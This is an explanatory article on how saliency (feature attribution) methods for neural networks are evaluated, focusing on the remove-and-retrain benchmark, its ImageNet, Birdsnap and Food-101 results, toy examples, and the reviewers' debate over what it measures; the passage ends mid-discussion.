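# Why no single benchmark reliably ranks saliency methods: remove-and-retrain tests and what they show

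## What do saliency methods compute, and why is it hard to tell which one is right?

A saliency method is a procedure for explaining a single decision of a trained neural network. It scores each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, by how much that part mattered to the output. Many papers call these methods "feature attribution methods". A developer might use the scores to debug a model, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

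Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Rank correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree; 1 means the same order.)

Nobody knows the true scores, so researchers compare the methods by indirect tests, which also disagree with one another. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed one such test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, and much later work builds on or disputes it. ROAR deletes the pixels a method ranks highest, trains a new network on what is left and records how far accuracy falls. Retraining takes a lot of computation, but it is meant to avoid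 problems with simpler tests.

### From a classifier to an attribution map

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and returns one score per class, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Here x is the input, xᵢ is one number in it, and S(x) is the score of the class under study. For a given x, a saliency method produces an attribution map, which is a list of scores, one for each xᵢ. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the image.

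The simplest method is the plain gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to deep image classifiers. It measures how fast the class score changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount:

Gᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network produces the whole map. But it only measures how the score responds to small changes around x. If a feature has already raised the score as far as it can, changing it slightly has no effect, so its gradient is zero no matter how much it contributed to the score. This is called saturation.

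Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to deal with it. The user first picks a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images this is commonly an all-black picture. The method then travels in a straight line from b to x and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ Gᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

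The scores add up to exactly S(x) − S(b), the change in the class score between the baseline and the input. The designers call this property completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. Hooker and colleagues used 25 points.

Other methods start from a different complaint, which is that gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person, and that most of the fluctuation means nothing. Their remedy was to make n copies of the image, add fresh random noise εₖ to each copy, and average the resulting maps:

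SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ Gᵢ(x + εₖ)

They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. Two variants keep the noisy copies and combine them differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each score before averaging:

SQᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ Gᵢ(x + εₖ)²

No paper had introduced this version. Hooker and colleagues included it because it was the default setting in the public SmoothGrad code. VarGrad, for which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the formula, takes the variance of the noisy scores, which is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

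VGᵢ(x) = SQᵢ(x) − SGᵢ(x)²

So SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded VarGrad as a series and found no term for the gradient at x itself, only terms for higher derivatives. VarGrad therefore measures how much the gradient varies around the image and ignores how large it is there. It isn't obvious why that should count as importance. (All three noise recipes also work on top of other maps, Integrated Gradients included.)

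*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which runs the gradient calculation backwards through the network but discards negative values at every rectified linear unit, a common component that passes positive numbers and blocks negative ones. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method of the same name, which uses the gradients that reach the last convolutional layer, whose outputs correspond to a small grid of image regions, to draw a coarse map of the regions that matter for a class.

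### One function, two correct answers

A function with two inputs is enough to make these methods disagree. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.3·x₂

at the point (2, 1), where the output is 1.3. The first term rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and stays flat after that. Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-variable version of it to show how saturation defeats the gradient.

At x₁ = 2 the first term is flat, so the gradient is (0, 0.3) and x₂ ranks first. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (2, 1). The slope in x₁ is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x₁ a score of 1. The score for x₂ is 0.3. The resulting map is (1, 0.3), which adds up to 1.3 as completeness requires and ranks x₁ first.

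Both calculations are correct. The gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change from the current input, while Integrated Gradients divides the total change in output from a zero baseline among the features. Someone who asks which feature "mattered" could reasonably mean either.

For the noise methods, noise of standard deviation 1 puts about 16% of the copies below x₁ = 1, where the slope is 1. The slope is 0 at the other copies.

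| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.3 | x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | x₁ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 0.3 | x₂ |
| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.3 | x₂ |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.16 | 0.09 | x₁ |
| VarGrad | 0.13 | 0 | x₁ |

VarGrad gives x₂ a score of zero because the slope in x₂ is the same everywhere and so has no variance. SmoothGrad-Squared ranks x₁ first here. If the noise is half as large, though, only about 2% of the copies land below 1, the scores become 0.02 for x₁ and 0.09 for x₂, and x₂ ranks first again. Integrated Gradients changes its ranking when the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey give a similar case with f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), where a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly and a baseline of (1, 0) assigns all of it to x₂. They call this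 "disagreement without error".

### Why there is no answer key

Users normally want an attribution map to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the map looks to a person. A map can have either quality without the other. They worry about a case in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

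Researchers can count a classifier's errors using a labeled test set, but they have no labels showing which inputs mattered to the model. Hooker and colleagues point out that if researchers knew what was important to the model, they wouldn't need to estimate it. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same argument about human judges, who can't grade a saliency map for faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the map.

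A network may classify a photo of a gazelle using something other than the gazelle, so the map that highlights the animal is not necessarily the right one. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, stress that a heatmap represents the classifier's view and need not match human intuition. For example, a handwritten 3 can be told apart from an 8 partly by the blank space on the left where an 8 would have a stroke, so a map that colours in the whole digit is a poor explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues make a related point about scoring maps by how much they highlight inside a human-drawn box around the object. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf, which the network may well use.

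Smilkov and colleagues admit that the speckle in gradient maps could be an accurate picture of a network that relies on scattered pixels. They had no ground truth, so they compared their smoother maps with the alternatives by eye, on a random sample of 200 images. This comparison shows that their maps are easier to read but can't establish whether they are more faithful to the network.

Measuring whether explanations help people do a task better doesn't reliably show which method is right either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the system chose which words or punctuation marks to highlight at random.

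Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no experimental test they could think of could distinguish faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or artefacts of altering the data. They argued from axioms instead, though later impossibility theorems have limited what this approach can achieve. Most of the field continued to look for experimental tests.

### The deletion test

Most people try the deletion test first. If a map is right about which pixels matter, destroying those pixels should lower the classifier's score more than destroying others. The test needs only the model, the image and the map's ranking of pixels, so nobody has to identify the important pixels in advance.

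Samek and colleagues set out a general version in 2015. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, sorted the squares by their heatmap scores, and overwrote them one at a time with random colours, most important first. After each step they ran the same, unchanged network again and noted the class score. Their summary number is the average drop. If S₀ is the score on the intact image and Sₖ the score after k squares are gone, then after L steps it is

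(1/(L+1)) · Σₖ (S₀ − Sₖ), with k running from 0 to L,

averaged over images. A larger number counts in the method's favour. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets, overwrote the first 100 squares (15.7% of the image), and repeated the procedure ten times to even out the randomness. As a control they also deleted squares in random order.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant, did best on all three datasets. All five researchers who ran the comparison had also co-written the paper that introduced the method. They argue that the test relies on an assumption independent of the method's own principle, which is a fair but limited defense. The gradient-based ranking did worse than a random order on one dataset, whose photographs came from a different collection than the network's training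 images.

The test can also remove the least important features first, in which case a good map should leave the score nearly unchanged for a long time. Samek and colleagues also measured the gap between the two curves, which is large for a good ranking because the score falls steeply when the most important features go first and slowly when the least important do. *RISE* (2018) measures the area under the curve when the most important pixels are removed first, with a smaller area being better. It pairs this with an insertion test, which adds pixels in order of importance and tracks how fast the class probability rises.

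The difficulty with all of these versions is that a network with a fixed number of inputs cannot take an image with missing pixels. Whoever runs the test has to choose a replacement value for the deleted pixels, such as black, grey, the average colour, a blur or random noise.

In the two-input example, the replacement value determines which method scores better. With a replacement value of (0, 0), deleting x₁ lowers the output from 1.3 to 0.3, while deleting x₂ lowers it only to 1.0. This makes x₁ look more important, so Integrated Gradients from zero scores better than the plain gradient. With a replacement value of (1, 0), deleting x₁ changes it from 2 to 1 and leaves the output at 1.3, while deleting x₂ still lowers the output to 1.0. Now x₂ looks more important, so the plain gradient scores better. Reversing the order of removal doesn't help, because with two features the map that scores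 better in one order also scores better in the other.

The drops also equal the Integrated Gradients values in the table: (1, 0.3) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 0.3) from a baseline of (1, 0). The match is exact because f is a sum of separate terms. But it shows that when a test and a method share a hidden assumption, their agreement can look like evidence that both are right.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the optimal method depends on how features are removed, even for linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Replacing feature i with zero changes the score by its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ. Integrated Gradients from zero calculates this product, so it is optimal. If uniform noise is added to the feature instead, the change depends on the weight and the noise but not on xᵢ, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become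 optimal. They also ran the deletion test on ResNet-50, a standard image network, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement value.

Samek and colleagues compared four replacement values on one dataset to find the best. With blurring, the network could still recognise the scene after the important regions had been removed, and the average colour was not much more destructive. Two kinds of random noise produced a much wider gap between the removal orders. But both orders came from relevance-propagation heatmaps, so the comparison already relied on those heatmaps being good. Picard and colleagues also found that the replacement values that removed information most effectively pushed the images furthest from anything the network had seen in training. A falling score may therefore reflect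 how unfamiliar the image has become more than the information it has lost, and Hooker and colleagues introduced retraining to separate the two effects.

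## How does the remove-and-retrain test work, and what did it find?

### Why train a new network?

Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy can fall solely because a network is unfamiliar with images that have pixels removed. Their ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, classified 76.68% of the intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test photograph with the average colour, the same network, without retraining, classified 0.5% correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

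Next they trained a new network from scratch on training photographs damaged in the same way, and it correctly classified 63.53% of the damaged test photographs. So the surviving pixels still held most of the information a network needs to classify them. Of the 76 percentage points of accuracy the original network lost, at most about 13 reflect missing information. The other 63 came from testing it on a kind of picture that was not in its training data.

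A network can classify photographs from so few pixels because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat each other. A ResNet-50 usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. A random tenth of those is about as many pixels as a 71 by 71 thumbnail contains, and most people can tell a dog from a fire engine in a thumbnail that size. Hooker and colleagues also removed 99% of the pixels, leaving the equivalent of a 22 by 22 image, and a retrained network still reached 45.40% accuracy.

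This is a serious problem for the plain deletion test. If random deletion already cuts the unchanged network's accuracy to 0.5%, a good saliency method can beat chance by at most half a percentage point. Deleting only a few pixels leaves more room for a difference, but then nobody can tell how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the altered images being unfamiliar to the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a 2023 paper that criticises remove-and-retrain on other grounds, notes that Dabkowski and Gal, and separately Fong and Vedaldi, raised this difficulty in 2017. The older tests altered only the test images, whereas Hooker and colleagues also altered the training images and trained a new network on them.

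### The procedure

The test needs a trained network, the labelled dataset it learned from and a saliency method. It then goes as follows.

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the dataset, training images included. Each map explains the score of the class that the network predicts, whether or not the prediction is right.
2. Sort the pixels of each image from the highest score to the lowest.
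3. Choose a fraction t and overwrite the top t of the pixels in each image with the dataset's average colour. The class labels stay the same.
4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat for other values of t, for other saliency methods and for a random ranking.

Write A(m, t) for the accuracy that a new network reaches after method m has chosen which fraction t of the pixels to delete. At a given t, the best method is the one with the lowest A(m, t), because deleting its favourite pixels did the most lasting damage. A method beats chance if

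A(m, t) < A(random, t).

When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images are removed, for example, the retrained model's accuracy must fall below 63.53% to show that a method identifies important pixels better than random selection does.

Retraining is meant to let the network learn that the replacement value, such as grey, carries no information about the class. The original network had no chance to learn this. It was trained on images where grey appeared in elephants, roads and overcast skies, so a photograph that is nine-tenths grey may push its scores strongly towards some class. Hooker and colleagues call this "new evidence" introduced by the deletion. The new network is trained on pictures of every class with grey patches and can learn to disregard them, at least as long as the pattern of the patches does not differ from class to class.

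Earlier deletion tests often removed squares of neighbouring pixels, as Samek and colleagues did, and used a sample of images. Hooker and colleagues removed single pixels and altered every image in each dataset.

ROAR produces one accuracy figure for a method on a whole dataset, so a doctor can't use it to check whether the heatmap on a particular scan is right. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) likewise notes that ROAR addresses which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones mattered to a specific prediction.

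### A toy problem with a known answer

Retraining takes the most compute of any step in the test, so Hooker and colleagues first checked whether it was necessary on a small artificial problem. Each example has 16 features, and only four of them carry information about the class. Because they had built the data, they knew the correct ranking of the features. They compared it with a random ranking and with the correct ranking reversed, which is the worst possible because it puts the twelve uninformative features first.

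Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under the upside-down ranking, as though that ranking had found important features. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until all twelve uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed, and then it fell. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that published the paper, wrote that only ROAR ranked the candidates correctly in this experiment.

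It may seem odd that deleting an uninformative feature can hurt a model at all. The reason is noise that the features share, which a model can subtract if it has a feature that measures the noise. Three features are enough to show this:

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = 2z + n, x₃ = n

Here the sign of z determines the class and n is noise. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and each feature also has a tiny amount of its own noise. A linear model fitted by least squares learns (x₂ − x₃)/2, which equals z. The model relies on x₃, which contains no information about the class by itself, and gives no weight to x₁, which does contain information about the class.

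Now run the deletion test on this fixed model. Replacing x₃ with its average, zero, turns the output into z + n/2, which has the wrong sign about 15% of the time. Replacing x₁ changes nothing. The test therefore puts the pure-noise feature above an informative one. If a new model learns from the data without x₃, it finds x₂ − x₁, which is z again, and its accuracy returns to nearly 100%. (Someone could fairly object that the first model did use x₃. The toy test counts a feature as important if it tells something about the class, which is a different standard.)

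The same example shows a weakness in the retrained test. Removing any one of the three features does no lasting harm to accuracy, because the other two are always enough to recover z. Accuracy may not change until a whole set of interchangeable features has been removed, and until then the test can't distinguish a correct ranking from a useless one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and measured accuracy at several removal fractions, from 10% to 90%, in the hope that some would be large enough to remove whole interchangeable sets.

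Hooker and colleagues also excluded models that use only some of several redundant features. Suppose two features, A and D, each fully determine the class, and the model reads only A. The correct ranking puts A first, but D can go anywhere because the model ignores it. If D happens to come last, the retrained model switches to D and accuracy holds up until the end. A random ranking will usually delete both features sooner, so accuracy will fall earlier and the random ranking will look better than the correct one. For such models, Hooker and colleagues advise recomputing the ranking after each round of retraining. They argue that deep networks don't need this because every feature contributes, and their experiments were too large to do it anyway.

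### 2,700 training runs

The main experiment used ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (49,829 pictures of birds sorted by species) and Food-101 (101,000 pictures of 101 dishes). On intact images, ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101.

Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 estimators, their word for procedures that rank pixels. The set includes three base methods (plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop), three noise recipes (SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad) applied to each base method, and squared versions of the base methods' scores. Every noise recipe used 15 noisy copies of each image. They used two controls, the random ranking and the Sobel filter, a fixed formula that marks edges, where an image changes sharply. The filter doesn't use the network, so a method that explains the network ought to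 beat it.

For each of the 18 estimators, they deleted the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels ranked most important. For the keep-and-retrain test, they kept those pixels and deleted the rest. This produced 180 altered versions of each of the three datasets (18 × 5 × 2), or 540 in all. They trained five networks on each version from different random starting weights and averaged the results. That took 2,700 training runs, 900 of them on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs.

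Generating the saliency maps also takes a lot of computation. Applying SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients requires 375 gradient computations per image (15 noisy copies times 25 points on the path). Over ImageNet's training and test images, that is about 500 million gradient computations for one method, before any retraining starts.

Few groups can run ROAR in full because it requires so much retraining. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that the number of retrainings ruled out ImageNet, so it uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) does the same for the same reason. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* applies ROAR to only two of the methods it studies, Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, which estimates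 a feature's contribution by running the model on many subsets of features. In November 2025, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* still listed the computation needed for exhaustive retraining as an unsolved problem.

### Results with 90% of the pixels gone

Hooker and colleagues published these accuracies, in percent, in 2019 for networks trained and tested on images with the top-ranked 90% of pixels removed. Lower accuracy is better for the saliency method.

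| Ranking used to delete pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random ranking | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad on gradients | 70.10 | 65.02 | 83.14 |
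| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Guided Backprop | 15.53 | 5.21 | 24.95 |
| VarGrad on Guided Backprop | 14.93 | 5.20 | 23.88 |

All three base methods did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, a new network trained on only the tenth of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked lowest reached 60.30% accuracy, compared with 38.12% for one trained on a random tenth.

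Plain SmoothGrad did no better, even though people often prefer its maps because they look cleaner. On Birdsnap, deleting the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad on gradients ranked highest lowered the new network's accuracy by less than two points compared with intact images. On ImageNet, averaging 15 noisy gradient maps gave a worse result than a single gradient map and took 15 times the computation. SmoothGrad did help Guided Backprop, lowering the new network's accuracy on ImageNet from 70.38% to 64.93%, but that is still slightly above the accuracy for the random ranking.

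By contrast, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat both the random ranking and the edge filter on every dataset, whichever base method they were applied to. On ImageNet, VarGrad on gradients reduced accuracy to 10.41%, about 53 points lower than random deletion did. The gap was already visible with a tenth of the pixels removed (69.24% against 72.65% for random deletion) and grew to about 30 points with half removed (39.23% against 69.13%).

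SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad usually scored similarly. Their formulas differ only by the square of the SmoothGrad average, and Hooker and colleagues suggest the scores may be close because this average is close to zero. On Birdsnap, the two results differ by a hundredth of a percentage point when the methods are applied to Guided Backprop. But on Food-101, when they were applied to gradients and 70% of the pixels were removed, accuracy after retraining was 38.88% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 52.05% for VarGrad.

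The best combination also depended on the dataset. Plain gradients were the best base on ImageNet and Food-101, and Guided Backprop was the best on Birdsnap. SmoothGrad-Squared did about 17 points better with gradients than with Guided Backprop on Food-101, but about 7 points worse on Birdsnap. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the best base may vary by task. Someone with a new dataset could choose an ensembling method from this table with some confidence, but would have to guess which base method to use with it.

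Hooker and colleagues offered only initial ideas about why squaring or taking the variance helps so much, and they called for more research. They found that squaring a single map gave a small gain but did not explain the rest of the improvement.

### Did the base methods lose at every level?

Hooker and colleagues write that the base methods "consistently perform worse" than the random ranking at all five fractions, and that this holds across all the datasets. Their own table of results does not quite bear this out. Three base methods, three datasets and five fractions make 45 comparisons, and the random ranking wins 42 of them. Guided Backprop wins the other three, all with 10% of the pixels deleted:

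| 10% of pixels deleted | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 72.65 | 60.11 | 80.66 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.29 | 58.47 | 80.06 |

From 30% onwards Guided Backprop loses everywhere.

These margins are small enough that they could be luck, which can be checked from the table. Deleting a random 90% of the pixels is the same treatment as keeping a random 10%, and Hooker and colleagues ran both as separate experiments. The three datasets and five fractions give 15 such pairs. Fourteen agree to within 0.27 points, and the other, on Birdsnap, differs by 0.88. On ImageNet no pair differs by more than 0.08, so Guided Backprop's lead of 0.36 points there is probably real. Birdsnap is less certain because its test set has only 2,443 pictures, which alone makes any single accuracy uncertain by about one point.

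This exception is small, but it matters because people look mostly at the brightest part of a heatmap. Of the five fractions, 10% comes closest to matching that part, and there one of the three base methods did only slightly better than chance. VarGrad on gradients lowered ImageNet accuracy by another three points at the same fraction.

The comparison with the edge filter needs a similar correction. Hooker and colleagues report that the base methods do on par with it or worse at every fraction of pixels deleted. But Guided Backprop beat the edge filter in eight of the nine comparisons with half the pixels deleted or fewer, though always by less than two points. The plain gradient also beat it on ImageNet with half the pixels deleted. In the published abstract, Hooker and colleagues say that many popular methods are "not better than" a random choice. That wording fits the numbers better than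 the stronger claim in the text.

The base methods' rankings must carry some information, even though they lost to the random ranking at the larger fractions. A ranking with no information would tie with the random one, apart from noise, but the base methods lost by 3 to 22 points with 90% of the pixels deleted. The information in their rankings therefore keeps useful pixels from being deleted. The edge filter, which certainly contains information about the image, also lost to the random ranking in 14 of 15 comparisons. Much of the later argument about ROAR concerns where this reversed information comes from, and the sign of the scores is a leading candidate.

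### How far does the test separate methods?

With 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst base methods were 3.6 points apart on ImageNet, 4.2 on Birdsnap and 5.2 on Food-101. Hooker and colleagues called this a "strikingly narrow range" for methods with such different formulas. The gap between the base methods and VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared was at least ten times as large in most cases.

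Within the narrow band, the order of the base methods changes with the dataset and the fraction deleted. The plain gradient comes first on ImageNet and Birdsnap, while Guided Backprop comes first on Food-101. On ImageNet, Guided Backprop is the best base method with 10% deleted and the worst with 90% deleted.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested boiling ROAR down to a single number, such as the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction deleted. The published table allows a rough version. Averaging the five ImageNet accuracies for each ranking gives:

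| Ranking | Mean ImageNet accuracy over the five fractions |
|---|---|
| VarGrad on gradients | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 42.3 |
| Random ranking | 68.7 |
| Edge filter | 70.6 |
| Plain gradient | 70.7 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.6 |

Averaged over the deletion fractions, the spread among the three base methods shrinks from 3.6 points to less than one, and Integrated Gradients no longer clearly beats Guided Backprop, as it did by two points with 90% of the pixels deleted. Judging by the duplicate runs, differences of this size on ImageNet are larger than the training noise, so the test does detect them. But the ranking depends on the fraction chosen and vanishes in the average, so it gives little help in choosing between the three.

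*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports a later experiment on CIFAR-10 with different methods, and the results were much the same. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and DeepSHAP (a method that approximates game-theoretic credit shares for deep networks), accuracy after retraining did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. For the other four methods, accuracy fell as pixels were removed. These were Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbations (which searches for the region of an image that matters most to the class score), and two methods that add noise to restrict the information reaching the classifier. The paper introduced one of those two, InputIBA.

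*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* agrees with the 2019 results for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, using different data and different competing methods. Among the better-performing methods, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations did slightly better than InputIBA, but smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap, so the ranking within this group may depend more on how smooth the maps are than on which features they identify.

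*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, which studies models that predict a quantity from a table of variables, also raises the possibility that most variables in its data can be replaced by combinations of the others. A retrained model would then stay accurate whichever variables were removed, and ROAR would separate methods poorly even if some were much better than others.

### The reviewers' dispute

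The 2019 NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about whether it was enough for the test to separate two methods from the rest. For the most critical reviewer, the main drawback was that, apart from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the test was "generally unable to discriminate the quality of different saliency methods". This reviewer thought the problem severely reduced the paper's significance and wanted Hooker and colleagues to find out why the metric behaved this way and fix it. They had explained why the two winning methods resembled each other, but not why the other methods looked so similar. Their only explanation for why the two differed from the rest was a remark that they capture whole objects better.

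The same reviewer suspected that ROAR might favour a certain "style" of map, coarse or fine-grained, regardless of what it showed about the network. The reviewer suggested comparing ROAR with the deletion test in *RISE*, which would take little compute because it needs no retraining. The reviewer also suggested either testing a coarse method such as Grad-CAM or dividing every map into patches of the same size, so that all the methods could be compared on equal terms.

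Hooker and colleagues told the NeurIPS reviewers that the variance of the results was very low for every dataset and estimator. The largest they had seen on ImageNet was 1.32%, for SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients. In the published table, VarGrad on gradients and the best base method are 56.34 points apart (66.75 minus 10.41) with 90% of the ImageNet pixels deleted, so the important gaps were far larger than the noise.

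That reply settles the worry about noise, which a more favourable reviewer had raised as a minor point. It doesn't really meet the harsh reviewer's objection, which was about what the difference in score between VarGrad and the gradient means. Nobody had doubted that the difference existed. The paper's only independent check is a toy problem with 16 features and a linear model. It shows that retraining can repair one specific failure of the deletion test, but not that a 56-point gap between two maps of a photograph is a gap in faithfulness. Without outside evidence on that, a bias towards coarse maps would look just like a success.

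The more favourable reviewer thought the harsh one was asking too much. This reviewer wrote that more analysis of the differences would be nice, but that ROAR is one of several ways to examine explanations and need not distinguish every method. The reviewer still rated the paper a 7, a good score, with somewhat less enthusiasm than before the discussion. The reviewer had also remarked that the paper uses ROAR to evaluate saliency methods and doesn't really evaluate ROAR, which seemed acceptable given how little agreement there was about what such tests should do.

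The favourable reviewer also suggested a different test, which was to train two identical networks from different random seeds and check whether a saliency method ranks the pixels similarly in both. A method whose maps differ greatly between the two would be inconsistent, which might help explain why the base methods did so badly. The test would not be conclusive, because two networks that score equally well may use different pixels.

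After the discussion, the harsh reviewer raised the paper's rating but kept the objections. The NeurIPS area chair, who wrote that the reviewers had discussed the paper "extensively and controversially", accepted it because the metric was straightforward and the results would interest the conference. The chair asked for significant changes to the exposition and a clearer account of what was new. The chair also thought the paper should mention the older literature on recursive feature elimination, which selects a model's inputs by repeatedly training it and dropping the features that contribute least. Recursive feature elimination retrains to build a better model, while ROAR retrains to evaluate an explanation of an existing one. The remaining reviewer called the idea "simple, original, and clever" and asked how scores from many new networks could answer a question about the original one.

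## Does the test judge the explained model or the data?

The NeurIPS reviewer who praised the idea also pressed this question. People use a saliency map to learn how their existing model makes decisions. ROAR trains many new models and measures their accuracy, so in the reviewer's view it doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the original model. The reviewer asked Hooker and colleagues to state more clearly what they were trying to measure.

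The reviewer's example was decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which pixels in the corner of the image also give away the class. Suppose a network has learned to look only at the corner. A faithful map highlights only the corner, and a developer can see from it that the network will fail on digits without the decoy. But when ROAR deletes the corner, the new network learns to read the digit instead, and accuracy stays high. A map that highlights both the corner and the digit would get a better score, although the original network ignored the digit.

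Another reviewer's summary of the paper describes important information as what "a classifier can use to predict the correct label". That covers what any classifier could use, but the developer wants to know what one particular classifier does use.

### Three pixels and three maps

Three-pixel images can illustrate the earlier case of a model that reads only one of two redundant features. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, x₁ and x₂ both equal the label, and x₃ is random noise. The model f = x₁ ignores x₂ and x₃, so a perfectly faithful attribution map is (1, 0, 0).

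ROAR needs a complete ranking, but the last two pixels are tied. Map A ranks the pixels x₁, x₃, x₂, and Map B ranks them x₁, x₂, x₃. Both rankings are equally faithful to the model. Map C ranks them x₂, x₁, x₃, which is wrong because the model ignores x₂.

Deleted pixels take their average value, 0.5. A new model trained on the altered images then reaches these accuracies, in percent:

| Pixels deleted | Map A (faithful) | Map B (faithful) | Map C (wrong) | Random ranking |
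|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 83 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With two pixels removed, map A leaves x₂, and the new model reads the label from it. Map B leaves only noise, so the new model has to guess. Lower accuracy counts in a method's favour, so B beats A, although the original model never used x₂. Map C scores the same as B. A random ranking leaves x₁ or x₂ in two images out of three, which gives 83% accuracy, so map A scores worse than a random ranking even though nothing in it is wrong.

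The older deletion test gets this case right. If f stays unchanged, deleting x₁ drops its accuracy to 50% immediately under A and B, while the first deletion under C does no harm. (In the earlier example with shared noise, the same test ranked a pure-noise feature above an informative one, so it isn't safe in general either.)

If the model is instead f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, it weights both copies of the label equally. The correct ranking then puts x₁ and x₂ level and x₃ last, so map B is right and map A is wrong. The table stays the same because the new models learn from the altered images and the labels. The original model can influence the result only through the maps, so the procedure doesn't check a map against the model it is supposed to explain.

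### Which replies meet the example?

Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks they measure are not the network that produced the maps, but they argue that the results are still meaningful. If accuracy drops, they reason, the deleted inputs were "very likely" informative to the original model. If it doesn't, either the original model had no use for those inputs or other inputs carry the same information.

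The first of these inferences fails in the three-pixel example. Under map B, accuracy falls by 50 points when the second pixel, x₂, is removed, even though the model f = x₁ doesn't use x₂. "Very likely" allows for exceptions, but how common they are depends on how often trained networks ignore informative inputs, and Hooker and colleagues don't estimate that.

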